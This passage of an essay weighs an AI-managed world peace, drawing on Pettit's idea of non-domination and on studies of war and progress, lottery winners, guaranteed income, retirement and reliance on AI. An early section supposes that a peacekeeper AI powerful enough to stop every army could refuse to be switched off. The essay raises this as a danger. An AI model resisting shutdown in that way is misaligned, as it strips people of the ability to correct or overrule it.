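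His warning is partly a prediction, like Rousse's, that people lose abilities they seldom use, and a careful AI might prevent that by making them practise. It could not so easily meet an objection that follows from the philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), which argues that freedom is non-domination. On this account, a person is free only if nobody can interfere in her choices at will. A slave whose kindly master never gives her an order is still unfree, because he could start giving orders at any time and she could not stop him. Mitelut and colleagues also borrow the term "non-domination" from Pettit, but they use it to mean having several valuable goals to choose from, which a generous master might allow his slave.

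*The Solved World*, an essay about a perfectly benevolent superintelligence, compares people living under one to slaves with a kind master. They might get every outcome they would endorse, yet have no standing to contest the system's decisions. The essay argues that even reserving politics and relationships for people would only create "enclosures", because the system would have decided how much freedom was good for us. That is true only if the system sets the boundaries. If people set them and can enforce them, they are no more enclosed than a nation that keeps its army out of politics. But a peacekeeper that could stop every army could also refuse to be switched off. If only good will kept it within its limits, people would again be in the slave's position.

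Nobody can yet guarantee that an AI will keep its aims, and the people able to reprogram it would be masters in the ordinary sense. Both points count against the objection that a machine cannot be a master because it has no will. On that view, a kind slave owner dominates his slave because he might change his mind, whereas a system that could never change its aims would be more like a law of nature.

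Pettit accepts that interference need not dominate people who control it. A drinker may give a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tell her to return it only at a day's notice. She interferes with him, but on terms that he set and can cancel. Extrapolated volition would not give people this control. Although the AI would act on their wishes, these would be the wishes of their predicted selves, and their actual selves could not cancel the arrangement. Yudkowsky wanted an off switch, and perhaps a "Last Judge" to inspect the predicted result, but only until the programmers set the AI irrevocably in motion. Until direct voting began, a citizen who disagreed with the AI's account of her wishes could not overrule it.

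On Pettit's view, something can still have gone wrong even if informed people would accept the peace, just as a person who willingly sells herself into slavery is still a slave. However, informed people who cared about non-domination would refuse to have a master, and an AI that served their considered wishes would not become one. It might stop the war in progress and then submit to an assembly that could overrule it or switch it off. The assembly could make a mistake, and war might return, so an AI aligned in this way would not provide the reliable peace assumed at the start of the argument.

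## Whether war and rivalry have produced progress

If war has driven progress, a peacekeeper that abolished war would slow the growth of knowledge even while people still had to work for a living. An assembly with the power to switch the system off would then have a reason to consider doing so. Because this argument is partly about the past, historical evidence bears on it directly.

The claim combines three possible causes of progress. Fighting kills people, destroys buildings and brings down governments. Preparing to fight means raising taxes, hiring engineers and testing weapons, which a state can do for decades without going to war. Independent states also compete peacefully for trade, scholars and prestige. At level 1, a peacekeeper would have to end the fighting. It would also end most of the preparation, because states would gain little from armies they could not use, and the peacekeeper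 could not permit weapons strong enough to defeat it. But peaceful rivalry could continue, so evidence that competition between states caused progress counts against AI-managed peace only if that competition depended on fighting or arming.

### Weapons and large states

The strongest statistical evidence for the importance of war concerns how states grew. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) used a database of 373 societies in 35 parts of the world, from 9600 BCE to 1900. They measured each society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchies, and how specialised its government was. They then tested all 131,072 possible combinations of 17 candidate causes, from irrigation and markets to human sacrifice, to find which best predicted these measures a century later, allowing for how complex the society already was.

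The spread of iron and cavalry had the strongest support as a predictor of growth. The variety and sophistication of a society's weapons and defences also helped to predict it, as did productive farming and a long history of farming. None of the other candidates had a consistent effect.

In a public debate that Turchin describes in *Is War Creative*, opponents of this view argued that war was only an unfortunate side-effect of growing complexity. The century's delay is evidence against the simplest form of that argument because the weapons came first, though some earlier change could have produced both the weapons and the complexity. The historian Walter Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History?*, thinks the theory doesn't easily explain the Inca, who built an enormous and varied empire without iron or horses. He also shows that historians hardly ever cite this research, so few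 specialists have compared its conclusions with the societies they know best.

Turchin and colleagues used weapons as their main measure of war because their theory concerns how much a society invests in defending itself rather than how many people die. They report that weapons correlate at more than 0.9 with a separate measure of the intensity of war. Weapons are therefore a good proxy for war, but it is hard to distinguish fighting from preparing to fight in the data. The theory depends on both, because it holds that societies organise themselves in response to threats and that badly organised ones disappear.

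Large states are also not the same thing as progress, since an empire can have nine ranks of officials and discover nothing. According to the Complexity Science Hub, the Viennese institute where Turchin works, he argues in a 2025 book that competition between societies produced oppression and inequality as well as institutions that improved people's lives. Large states do help knowledge grow, because they can support full-time scholars. But they already exist, and peace would not dissolve them even if it took war to create them.

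### Divided Europe and united China

Many scholars since Montesquieu have credited Europe's later success to its division into many states. But Ko, Koyama and Sng note in *Unified China; Divided Europe*, an early version of their research, that for much of history the most developed region in the world was China, which was usually a single empire.

In the published version, Ko and colleagues (2018) explain the contrast by the threats each region faced. China faced a severe threat of invasion from one direction, which favoured a single government, while Europe faced smaller threats from several directions and stayed divided. They argue that unity let China tax its people less, so its population grew faster in peacetime, but also left China more vulnerable to occasional disasters. They check this account against records of wars, capital cities, taxes and population, but they do not measure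 invention, which leaves open whether division made Europe more inventive.

A study of these two regions probably cannot settle that. Europe had many states and many wars, but also a long coastline, a common language of scholarship and, after 1492, easy access to the Americas. There is only one Europe, so no statistical method can vary one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

The economic historian Philip Hoffman made the most specific case for war itself in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). European rulers fought almost constantly for glory and territory, and their costs were similar enough to keep them all in the contest. They used gunpowder weapons, learned from each war and copied one another's improvements. China also fought often, but mostly against nomads on horseback, against whom early guns were of little use. Hoffman estimates that a French infantryman's rate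 of fire rose at least sixfold between 1600 and 1750, or about 1.2 per cent a year, which is remarkably fast for an economy without factories. But this was an improvement in killing, and Hoffman is explaining conquest, not civilian inventions such as the steam engine. He also found that European weapons kept improving rapidly after 1815, when the great powers fought each other less, because governments paid for research during an armed peace. This suggests that preparing for war could produce much of the improvement in weapons that had previously come from fighting.

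In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Scheidel argues more broadly that modern growth became possible because no empire ever again controlled most of Europe after Rome fell, so rulers, cities and churches limited one another's power. War is part of his explanation, but so is the freedom to take an unwelcome idea elsewhere. Columbus, for example, failed to persuade the king of Portugal to back his voyage, and Castile later paid for it.

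A simple calculation shows how much this freedom could matter. Suppose each ruler has a one in five chance of backing a proposal. A single emperor would refuse it 80 per cent of the time. Five independent rulers would all refuse it with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so at least one would back it about 67 per cent of the time. This doesn't require war, although it gives foolish proposals five chances too. The rulers do have to judge independently. If five governments at peace all relied on the same AI system for advice, they would tend to refuse the same proposals, and having five governments would improve a proposal's chances much less.

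### Discovery in wartime

The American psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested political division and war separately. His summaries in *Abstracts 1-199* describe a study of 127 generations of European history, which found that creative people were more likely to develop when Europe was more divided. A year later, he re-examined the idea using 122 twenty-year generations. Division and creativity still went together, but division in one generation no longer reliably predicted creativity in the next, and he concluded that his original hypothesis was probably too simple. He also studied 2,012 Western thinkers and found that their eminence was related to political division but not to the intensity of war. This is some of the most direct evidence that rivalry matters more than violence, though it concerns philosophers rather than engineers.

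Simonton compared war and science in seven European countries, using 25-year periods as generations, and the results differed by country. In England and Russia, more war in one generation was followed by more science in the next, while in Spain it was followed by less. In France, war and science rose together within the same generation. In Holland, more science was followed by less war. Germany and Italy showed no significant relationship. Testing three possible relationships in each of seven countries makes 21 tests, and chance alone would produce about one significant result at the usual threshold. Simonton found five, but they conflict with one another, and each is based on only 14 or 16 periods.

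Simonton thought that such long periods might hide the effect, so in *Techno-Scientific Activity and War* (1980) he looked at single years. He counted the discoveries and inventions that six histories and chronologies listed for each year from 1500 to 1903, and compared the totals with the number of states taking part in four kinds of war. Discovery declined during wars between European powers and during wars to defend Europe against outsiders such as the Ottomans. Civil wars and imperial wars made no difference. The four kinds of war together explained only about 5 per cent of the variation, while historians' tendency to date events to round-numbered years explained about 15 per cent.

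Such a dip may only be a delay, since a chemist who joins the army in 1813 may publish in 1816. Yearly figures could also miss a benefit that takes decades to appear. In a review of such research, Simonton suggested that political events mostly affect gifted people while they are growing up and hardly disturb them as adults. Europe also consisted of rival states throughout these four centuries, so rivalry hardly varies in the data and year-to-year changes cannot reveal its effect. The study is good evidence against the idea that fighting promotes discovery while it lasts, but it provides little evidence about the other two causes.

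When Simonton compared generations between 1500 and 1900, those with more war casualties had fewer medical discoveries. Popular accounts, however, often present medicine as the exception that benefits from war, because armies give surgeons so much practice.

### Composers under attack

Music is a useful comparison because governments rarely need it to win a war. Borowiecki and O'Hagan (2013), in *Impact of war on individual life-cycle creativity*, compared the yearly output of 115 prominent composers born after 1800 with the incidence of wars. They found that war reduced output, but called the evidence tentative because the sample was small and their measure of creativity was limited.

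The average combines wars that had different effects. In *Music Under Pressure*, Borowiecki and Law (2026) compare composers of the same age in peace and in war, again using a sample of 115. Composers whose country was defending itself produced at least as much as in peacetime, and more at most ages. Wars of aggression tended to disrupt musical life without this benefit, and civil wars were especially destructive. Borowiecki and Law suggest that being attacked gave a country an urgent use for music. Shostakovich worked on his Seventh Symphony in besieged Leningrad, and it became a symbol of the city's resistance.

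This is the best evidence here for the idea that danger gives people a reason to work. It concerns purpose more than rivalry, since the composers were not trying to outdo enemy composers. But the result may partly reflect how Borowiecki and Law measured output. They counted major works using a 1978 reference book, and they argue that wartime audiences made certain pieces famous. So a symphony may count as major because of the siege, when an equally good one from a quiet year does not. Comparing averages by age also does not rule out other differences between composers who lived through invasions and those who did not.

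The sample also includes only people who became prominent. George Butterworth, a promising English composer, died on the Somme in 1916 at 31 and left only a handful of works. A young man who died there before writing anything does not appear in any data about composers. The same bias affects the history of states and inventions, because ruined cities leave fewer records and apprentices who are killed never go on to patent inventions. Studies of this kind therefore probably underestimate what war destroys.

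### Broken contacts and lost output

War can hold back research even away from the fighting. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines how the First World War and the boycott that followed cut scientists off from colleagues in enemy countries. It compares scientists who had relied on the latest research from abroad with those who had relied on research from home. After 1914 the first group published less in leading journals, produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer of the new terms that later appeared in patents. Because both groups lived through the war, the comparison isolates the effect of lost contact from that of the general disruption. It also shows that rivalry can harm research without violence if it stops scientists from reading each other's work.

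In *The Price of War* (2024), Federle and colleagues estimate that a major war also reduces output by about 30 per cent in the country where the fighting takes place. Some countries rebuild quickly, as West Germany and Japan did in Olson's account. But a country has to grow much faster for years just to reach the output it would have had without the war.

### Public money and urgency

People who credit war with progress usually point to inventions such as radar and the mass production of penicillin. Both owed a great deal to the Office of Scientific Research and Development, through which the American government paid universities and firms for research during the Second World War. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on every invention the office funded and found that its spending helped create technology clusters across the country, with more high-tech companies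 and jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s. The clusters seem to have kept growing because researchers and firms benefit from being near one another.

The laboratories were thousands of miles from the battlefields, so local fighting cannot explain this growth. But comparing places can overstate the national gain. If a cluster near Boston grew partly by attracting engineers from Ohio, the country gained less than Boston did. Gross and Sampat also had no peacetime programme of the same size to compare with the wartime one.

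Other research suggests that public research funding matters more than war itself. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen used changes in military research budgets to estimate how public funding affects firms' research spending in rich countries. A 10 per cent increase in government funding led firms to raise their own research spending by 5 to 6 per cent. This is evidence that preparing for war has benefits, but civilian funding has similar effects. Azoulay and colleagues (2019) found that an extra 10 million dollars in medical research funding from the US National Institutes of Health led to 2.7 more patents by private firms.

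A defender of war can reply that governments do not spend this much on research in peacetime. The United States had never done so before the Second World War, and no government is likely to fund a new Office of Scientific Research and Development out of curiosity. Patent counts cannot refute this argument, because it is about what governments are willing to fund, but research funding during the covid-19 pandemic is a counterexample.

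Governments paid for Covid-19 vaccines in advance in 2020, and the first ones were in use within a year. The urgency came from a deadly disease rather than a military threat. At level 1 of AI-managed peace, epidemics, floods and failed harvests would still create that kind of urgency. From level 3 onward there would be far fewer of them, but any slowdown in progress would then result from the end of hardship rather than the end of war.

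### The decades since 1945

The great powers have avoided full-scale war with one another since 1945, apart from the fighting between Chinese and American troops in Korea, but they have never stopped competing, so the period is a partial test of whether progress needs fighting. According to the economic historian Angus Maddison, world output per person grew by about 0.9 per cent a year between 1913 and 1950, which included both world wars. It grew by almost 3 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973, and by about 1.3 per cent from then until 1998. The earlier period also included the Great Depression, and some of the later growth was recovery. Still, it is hard to conclude from these figures that progress depends on great powers fighting each other.

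The period is weaker evidence about the effects of preparing to fight. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States founded NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, which later funded the network that grew into the internet. By the mid-1960s the American government was spending nearly 2 per cent of national income on research and development. Even the race to the Moon, which involved no combat, used rockets derived from missiles, and fear of a Soviet attack motivated much of its funding. AI-managed peace would remove that fear. But growth slowed after 1973 while the Cold War continued, so an arms race is not enough to keep growth high.

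Japan is perhaps the closest example of a country under a peacekeeper. For decades it relied on American protection and spent only about 1 per cent of its national income on defence, while its firms competed fiercely and came to lead the world in cars and electronics. Its economy then stagnated in the 1990s under the same protection. Japan shows that a country can be highly inventive while another country keeps it safe. But it also borrowed technology from an ally that was arming heavily, which no country could do if the whole world had disarmed.

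### When AI systems do the research

The evidence supports the rivalry argument only on research funding and independent judgement. Ending war could slow human research if governments lost their main reason to pay for it and found no other, and the evidence for this is fairly good. A peacekeeper could also do harm if it merged the world's states or led them all to make the same decisions, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. Peace alone would cause neither problem, because a world without war could keep its research budgets and separate governments. None of these studies measured drive, so they cannot show that peace makes people listless.

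They also all concern research by people, whom someone had to pay, protect and persuade. AI systems might not need generous funding from a frightened government, and knowledge could grow quickly without any rivalry between states. Independent judgement might still be valuable, since five different systems could notice possibilities that five copies of one system would all miss. But a system that could easily test every proposal would need a second opinion less than the king of Portugal did.

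The past is a poor guide to how human researchers would fare, because they have never competed with a machine that could do all their work for almost nothing. Rivalry between states helped talented people partly because rulers needed them, and a ruler would have no reason to keep an engineer if a machine could do her job.

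## Whether people stop striving when need is removed

At level 3 of AI-managed peace, nobody has to work to eat. The argument from comfort predicts that people would then make less effort or lose the sense that their effort matters. No society has reached that level, but some individuals have come close by winning a lottery, joining a cash experiment or retiring on a pension. Others have lost their jobs and stayed poor. Studies of these groups have mostly recorded paid work and satisfaction, which are imperfect measures of drive and purpose. For example, a woman who leaves a warehouse job to write a novel works fewer paid hours but may be trying harder.

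### Lottery winners

Rich and poor people differ in health, schooling and much else, so simply comparing them cannot isolate the effect of money. Lotteries help because they hand out money by chance. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) matched players in three Swedish lotteries to official earnings records, giving a sample of about 200,000 people aged 21 to 64. They compared only players whose prizes differed by luck, such as subscribers of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets in the same draw.

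A prize of 1 million kronor, about $140,000, reduced a winner's earnings by about 11,000 kronor a year, or 5.5 per cent of the average. Winners worked 1.3 hours less a week and were 2 percentage points less likely to be working at all. They cut back almost at once, and their earnings stayed lower for more than ten years. They were no more likely than other players to change employer or occupation. They also earned less from self-employment, so few seem to have used the money to start a business.

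A million kronor was only about six years' income for a typical Swede, so most winners still needed a job. But one of the lotteries paid some winners between 10,000 and 50,000 kronor a month for 10 to 50 years. At the 2 per cent interest rate that Cesarini and colleagues use, 25,000 kronor a month for 25 years is worth about 5.9 million kronor as a lump sum. They estimate that annual earnings fall by about 1.1 per cent of the prize, or about 64,000 kronor here, which is roughly a third of average earnings. Someone guaranteed a comfortable income for 25 years would then still earn about two thirds as much from work as before. This is an extrapolation, because few people won that much, although Cesarini and colleagues found little sign that large prizes have disproportionate effects.

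Other evidence suggests larger effects. The households of American lottery winners earn about 50 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income in a given period, though this estimate depends on how researchers assume winners spread a prize over their lives. Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen found in *The Carnegie Conjecture* (1993) that Americans who inherited more than about $150,000 were roughly four times as likely to leave the workforce as those who inherited less than $25,000. Inheritances are not randomly assigned, but large ones come closer than most lottery prizes to removing the need to work.

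Lottery winners do not seem to regret the money. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) analysed 3,362 responses from Swedish players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Each $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This small gain showed no sign of fading and came mostly from satisfaction with personal finances. The estimated effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and could be zero.

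The survey did not measure purpose separately, but the mental-health index included questions about feeling important and being able to solve everyday problems, according to the Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*. The margin of error makes it unlikely that winning $100,000 lowered this index by more than about 0.02 standard deviations. A collapse of purpose would probably have lowered it further, but a mild decline could have gone undetected because the index also included questions about sleep and anxiety.

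### A thousand dollars a month

Lottery players are mostly middle-aged and not especially poor, whereas a trial in Texas and Illinois studied people aged 21 to 40 with low incomes. Two charities gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 participants and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000. Participants' households had earned about $29,900 a year on average, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40 per cent. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two randomly assigned groups.

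*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, as revised in January 2026, reports that the payments made recipients 4.1 percentage points less likely to work. Recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and the payments reduced their other income by about $1,800 a year. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. An earlier abstract of the paper gave a fall of 2.0 points in employment and about $1,500 in income. The employment estimate depends heavily on the data used. The fall is 2.3 points using surveys alone and 6.6 points using employers' reports alone, but those reports leave out some temporary and freelance work.

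Diaries that participants kept on their phones show that recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues ruled out even small increases in childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients became more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks, but the number who started one did not rise significantly. Some recipients in their twenties may have stayed in education longer, though that result could be chance. Well-being rose in the first year and then returned to the comparison group's level.

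These results are evidence against the hope that people freed from need will turn to ambitious projects, and also against the fear that they will give up, since recipients reduced their hours by only about 5 per cent. But recipients knew the payments would end after three years, and someone who abandoned her career at 30 would have had to rebuild it at 33. The effects grew during the trial and then seemed to shrink near its end, when recipients were looking harder for jobs.

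Smaller trials have had more encouraging results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots in the United States* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, found that payments raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised pilots with published employment results. Only four of these pilots paid 500 people or more. If a trial compares 100 recipients with 100 non-recipients, and about half of each group would work anyway, chance alone typically shifts the difference in employment between the groups by about 7 percentage points. Most small pilots therefore could not detect an effect of the size that Vivalt and colleagues found. The Economic Security Project's *What happens to work when people receive a guaranteed income* (2026), an advocacy memo, concludes that cash strengthens employment, based partly on substantial rises in full-time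 work in nearly 60 per cent of the programmes with relevant findings. That figure gives small and large programmes equal weight, and the memo combines randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts.

### People who lose their jobs

*Marienthal* (1933), the best-known study of unemployment, seems to show much worse effects than a few lost hours of work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed, leaving about three quarters of its 478 families with nobody in work. The villagers did less with their free time, although they had more of it than ever. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half in two years, even though the library had stopped charging. Men stopped repeatedly as they walked down the main street, and many could not say how they had spent the day. Women walked faster because they still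 had households to run. The researchers described most families as resigned, meaning that they kept their homes in order but no longer made plans.

Marienthal is poor evidence on whether comfort makes people stop striving, because its people were losing their income along with their work. The families that coped best had about 34 schillings a month per adult or the equivalent in children, while the most apathetic families had about 19. The researchers also had no similar village with an open factory for comparison.

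A later experiment, reported in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley, Lane and Zahra, 2022), tested the effects of work and money separately among 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. Some refugees received paid work, others received the same amount of money without work, and the rest received neither. Work improved psychological well-being much more than money did, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. The refugees were very poor and had little else to do, so a job may have meant more to them than it would to someone with a comfortable income and a choice of hobbies. Still, the result suggests that a guaranteed income would not replace everything a job provides.

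### Retirement

Retirement resembles AI-managed peace more than unemployment does, because most retired people have an income and nobody expects them to look for a job. *Purpose in Life in Older Adults*, a review, cites a meta-analysis which found that retired people report less purpose, on average, than people who still work. However, illness can cause both retirement and a loss of purpose, so retirement itself might be harmless.

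In *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021) tried to separate the effect of retirement from that of ill health, using data on 8,113 Americans. Social Security gives people a financial reason to retire at particular ages, such as 62, when most can first claim a pension. Few people's health changes suddenly at 62, so a jump in purpose around that age is probably due to retirement. Using this method, they found that retirement caused a sizable increase in purpose, and that people of lower socioeconomic status who left unsatisfying jobs accounted for the gain.

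The method assumes that reaching a pension age affects purpose only by making people retire. It also measures the effect only on people who retire because they reach that age, so it provides little evidence about a surgeon who would have worked until 75. Even so, the results are some of the best evidence against the claim that people need to be needed at work. A warehouse worker's job may have mattered to customers waiting for their parcels and still have given her less purpose than her garden and grandchildren.

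The way people retire also seems to matter. *From work-unit member to social individual*, an observational study in China, found that people who described their retirement as abrupt tended to have worse depressive symptoms in later years than those who had retired gradually and by choice. Some of the difference reflected how well they had reorganised their leisure, and it was largest among people with little money or support. They described their retirement in retrospect, so depression may have affected how they remembered it. Lewis and Hill, in *Does being active mean being purposeful in older adulthood*, found that older Americans reported more purpose at times when they did more in their leisure. Being active may give people purpose, but the effect could also run the other way.

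### Why a windfall differs from a lay-off

To explain what she had seen in Marienthal, Jahoda argued in *Employment and Unemployment* (1982) that a job gives people more than wages. It organises their day, brings them into contact with people outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them a status and keeps them active. A weaver who loses her job loses all of this along with her pay, whereas a lottery winner usually keeps her job and these benefits with it. If she does leave, she can choose when and tell people she was lucky.

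Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found in *Changing Identity* (2014) that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. They were still out of work, but their status had changed because they no longer belonged to a group whose members were supposed to be working. This is encouraging for AI-managed peace, in which nobody would have to feel ashamed of being idle. But people can be satisfied without having drive, and the same shame may be part of what gets them to make an effort.

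At level 3, people would resemble lottery winners, able to keep their jobs but not dependent on them. At level 4, they would be more like weavers with generous pensions, secure but unable to keep their jobs even if they wanted to. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, points out that women excluded from paid work in the past found meaning in relationships and community life, which shows that purpose does not require a salary. But those women's families could not have managed without them, whereas families at level 4 could.

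### Rich countries and poor ones

If need gives people purpose, people in poor countries should report more of it, and they do. *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations* (Oishi and Diener, 2014) used a Gallup survey of 132 countries that asked people whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning. People in rich countries were less likely to say yes, although they were more satisfied with their lives.

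Religion may explain this. Stevenson reports that the link between income and meaning disappeared when Oishi and Diener adjusted for how religious each country was. But Norris and Inglehart argue in *Sacred and Secular* (2004) that people become less religious as their lives become more secure. If they are right, security may reduce meaning by reducing faith, and adjusting for religion would hide that effect. Even then, the loss of meaning would come from declining faith rather than idleness, and a secure society that stayed religious might avoid it.

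The comparison has other weaknesses. A yes-or-no question cannot show how strong a sense of purpose is, and people may understand it differently in different languages. Poor countries also tend to have larger families and closer communities, so poverty itself may not be what gives people meaning. Within a country, the pattern can reverse. Stevenson cites a Japanese government survey that began in 2024 and asks people to rate their *ikigai*, their sense of what makes life worth living, from 0 to 10. Richer people reported slightly more of it, but volunteering and taking part in community life mattered much more than income. Across countries, she also finds little connection between average income and whether people had felt proud, been bored or done something interesting the day before.

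Stevenson concludes that higher incomes do very little to increase meaning and do not reliably protect it. The evidence supports this conclusion better than the claim that comfort destroys purpose. If volunteering is as important as the Japanese data suggest, a peaceful and prosperous society would still need people for volunteers to help.

### Moderate hardship

Another version of the argument is that hardship strengthens people, so anyone protected from it would be fragile. The best-known support for this idea is *Whatever Does Not Kill Us* (2010), by Seery, Holman and Silver. They surveyed 2,398 Americans repeatedly over several years and asked how many of 37 kinds of bad event had happened to them. People who had been through some adversity reported less distress and more satisfaction than people who had been through either a lot or none. Recent misfortunes also seemed to affect them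 less. In a laboratory study, Seery and colleagues (2013) found that people who had been through a moderate amount of adversity coped better with holding a hand in ice-cold water.

Researchers cannot randomly assign people a moderate number of misfortunes. People who report none may have forgotten some or led unusually isolated lives, and stressed people may remember more bad events than contented people do. Frazier and colleagues (2009) questioned students before and after a trauma and found that the growth students believed they had experienced had little relation to how they had actually changed.

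Seery, Holman and Silver also tested for a U-shaped relationship by fitting a quadratic curve, a method that can produce a U where none exists, as Simonsohn showed in *Two Lines* (2018). Suppose that average distress is 0 among people with 0, 5 or 10 bad events, 1 among those with 15, and 2 among those with 20. More adversity never lowers average distress in this example. But the best-fitting quadratic curve falls from 0.03 at no events to −0.11 at five before it rises, which looks like a small benefit from a little hardship. Simonsohn recommends fitting two straight lines and claiming a U only if one slopes significantly down and the other significantly up.

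Even if the finding is correct, it barely applies to level 3. The list of bad events included bereavement, serious illness and the end of relationships, many of which would still happen in a world without war or want, so people there might still face a moderate amount of adversity. The study also measured how well people coped with misfortune, and someone who copes well may still lack the drive to write a symphony.

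### The mouse enclosure

People who think abundance ruins societies often cite an experiment on mice. In July 1968 John Calhoun, a researcher at the US National Institute of Mental Health, put four pairs of mice in a pen about 2.6 metres square, which he called Universe 25. He gave them food, water and nesting material, and kept out predators. The population doubled about every 55 days until it reached 620, then grew more slowly and peaked at 2,200 after a year and a half. By then males without territories were gathering in the middle of the pen and attacking one another, while mothers neglected or injured their young. Some of the last males to grow up did little except eat, sleep and groom themselves. Soon after the peak no more young survived, and in 1973 the colony died out.

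In *AI and the Hidden Price of Comfort* (2025), a talk warning that AI will remove struggle from life, Popgeorgiev says that Calhoun's mice "died from comfort", that the colony vanished in about two years, and that Calhoun repeated the experiment more than twenty times with the same result. The colony in fact lasted nearly five years. The number 25 refers to a series of enclosures of various designs for rats and mice, many of which Calhoun shut down early, so it does not mean that he saw the same collapse 25 times.

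Comfort is also an unlikely cause. The first mice had the most food and space per head, and they bred rapidly. The trouble began as the pen filled up, eventually to more than 300 mice per square metre of floor. Calhoun blamed the number of young adults competing for too few places in the group. In the wild, the losers could have left, but the walls of the pen prevented that. To separate the effects of abundance from those of crowding, he would have needed a second colony with as much food but more room. All the mice descended from eight animals, so inbreeding may also have played a part.

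Crowding could have harmed the mice even though the nest boxes, which had room for 3,840, were never full, because a mouse still had to fight its way past hundreds of others to eat. People respond to crowding differently from mice. In experiments described in *Crowding and Behavior* (1975), the psychologist Jonathan Freedman put people in small or large rooms for several hours and found that crowding alone had no consistent harmful effect. A few hours in a room is a much milder test than a lifetime in a pen, but people can also invent new occupations, change their rules and decide to have fewer children. Universe 25 supports very little about human societies, and what it does suggest concerns crowding and a shortage of social roles more than comfort.

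### When everyone is secure

Everyone in these studies lived among people who still worked and were needed. A Swedish lottery winner's friends still had jobs, her children's teachers still prepared them for careers, and she could always find someone to help. This limitation comes from the same methods that make the studies reliable. In its summary of a study of American lottery winners, the Becker Friedman Institute explains that researchers need a windfall that reaches one person rather than the whole economy, because otherwise prices and preferences might also change, as they would for everyone under AI-managed peace.

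Security could reduce a person's effort by a very different amount if everyone else became secure too. Suppose that security alone makes a person reduce her effort by 5 per cent, and that she reduces it by a further s per cent for every 1 per cent that other people reduce theirs. If only she becomes secure, her effort falls by 5 per cent. If everyone does, the percentage fall, F, satisfies F = 5 + sF, so F = 5/(1 − s). When s is 0.5, effort falls by 10 per cent, and when s is 0.9, it falls by 50 per cent. But s could be negative, for example if employers who are short of staff raise wages. If s is −0.5, effort falls by only about 3.3 per cent. A lottery study can estimate the 5 per cent effect of a person's own security, but it can't estimate s.

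Clark, in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), found that unemployed people in Britain, particularly men, were less unhappy when more of the people around them were also out of work. Under AI-managed peace, being out of work alongside many others might therefore protect people's well-being while weakening the pressure on them to strive.

A few communities have given unearned income to everybody. Alaska pays all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth, which came to $1,606 in 2019. Jones and Marinescu (2022) found that the dividend did not reduce employment overall, although part-time work increased. They suggest that residents' spending creates jobs, which offsets any tendency to work less. The payment is far too small to live on, and spending would create few jobs for people if machines could do the work.

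Children may respond differently from adults. Akee and colleagues (2010) studied the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina, which began sharing casino profits with its members in the 1990s. Children from the poorest households that received several thousand dollars a year had completed about one more year of school by age 21. The unearned income evidently did not make them listless, but there were still jobs that school could prepare them for.

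The average player in the Swedish study of earnings was about 48 and had formed the habit of working when everyone around her had to work. Someone born at level 3 would grow up without that habit, and her parents and teachers might have too. If people depend on such habits to keep making an effort, a secure society could look healthy for decades, until those who had once needed to work had died.

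## Whether reliance on AI weakens skill and persistence

Habits of effort could weaken long before everyone is secure, because people already give AI systems tasks they used to practise. A student who badly needs to pass an exam can still lose a skill by letting a chatbot do her homework. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have begun to measure this, but in people who still have to work. AI-managed peace would remove that need, which is one of the main reasons to stay in practice.

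### How delegation feeds on itself

People who delegate a task do not practise it, so they get worse at it. As they get worse, delegating it again becomes more attractive.

Suppose a student does a problem herself if she expects it to take less than ten minutes, and otherwise gives it to an AI. The time she needs falls by 2 per cent with each problem she does and rises by 2 per cent with each one she delegates. If she starts at nine minutes, she does every problem herself, and after 30 problems she needs about five minutes (9 × 0.98³⁰ ≈ 4.9). If she starts at eleven, she delegates every problem, and after 30 she would need about twenty minutes (11 × 1.02³⁰ ≈ 19.9). The two-minute difference at the start has grown to about fifteen minutes.

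Her patience may also shrink. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest that people who see a machine finish a task in seconds come to expect tasks to take seconds, so working alone feels harder. If this lowered the student's limit from ten minutes to eight, she would delegate even if the task first took her nine minutes, and her own time would rise to about sixteen. Liu and colleagues add that people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they can do. An exam, a strict employer or enjoyment of the work can break the loop, but from level 3 onward the exam and the employer would matter less.

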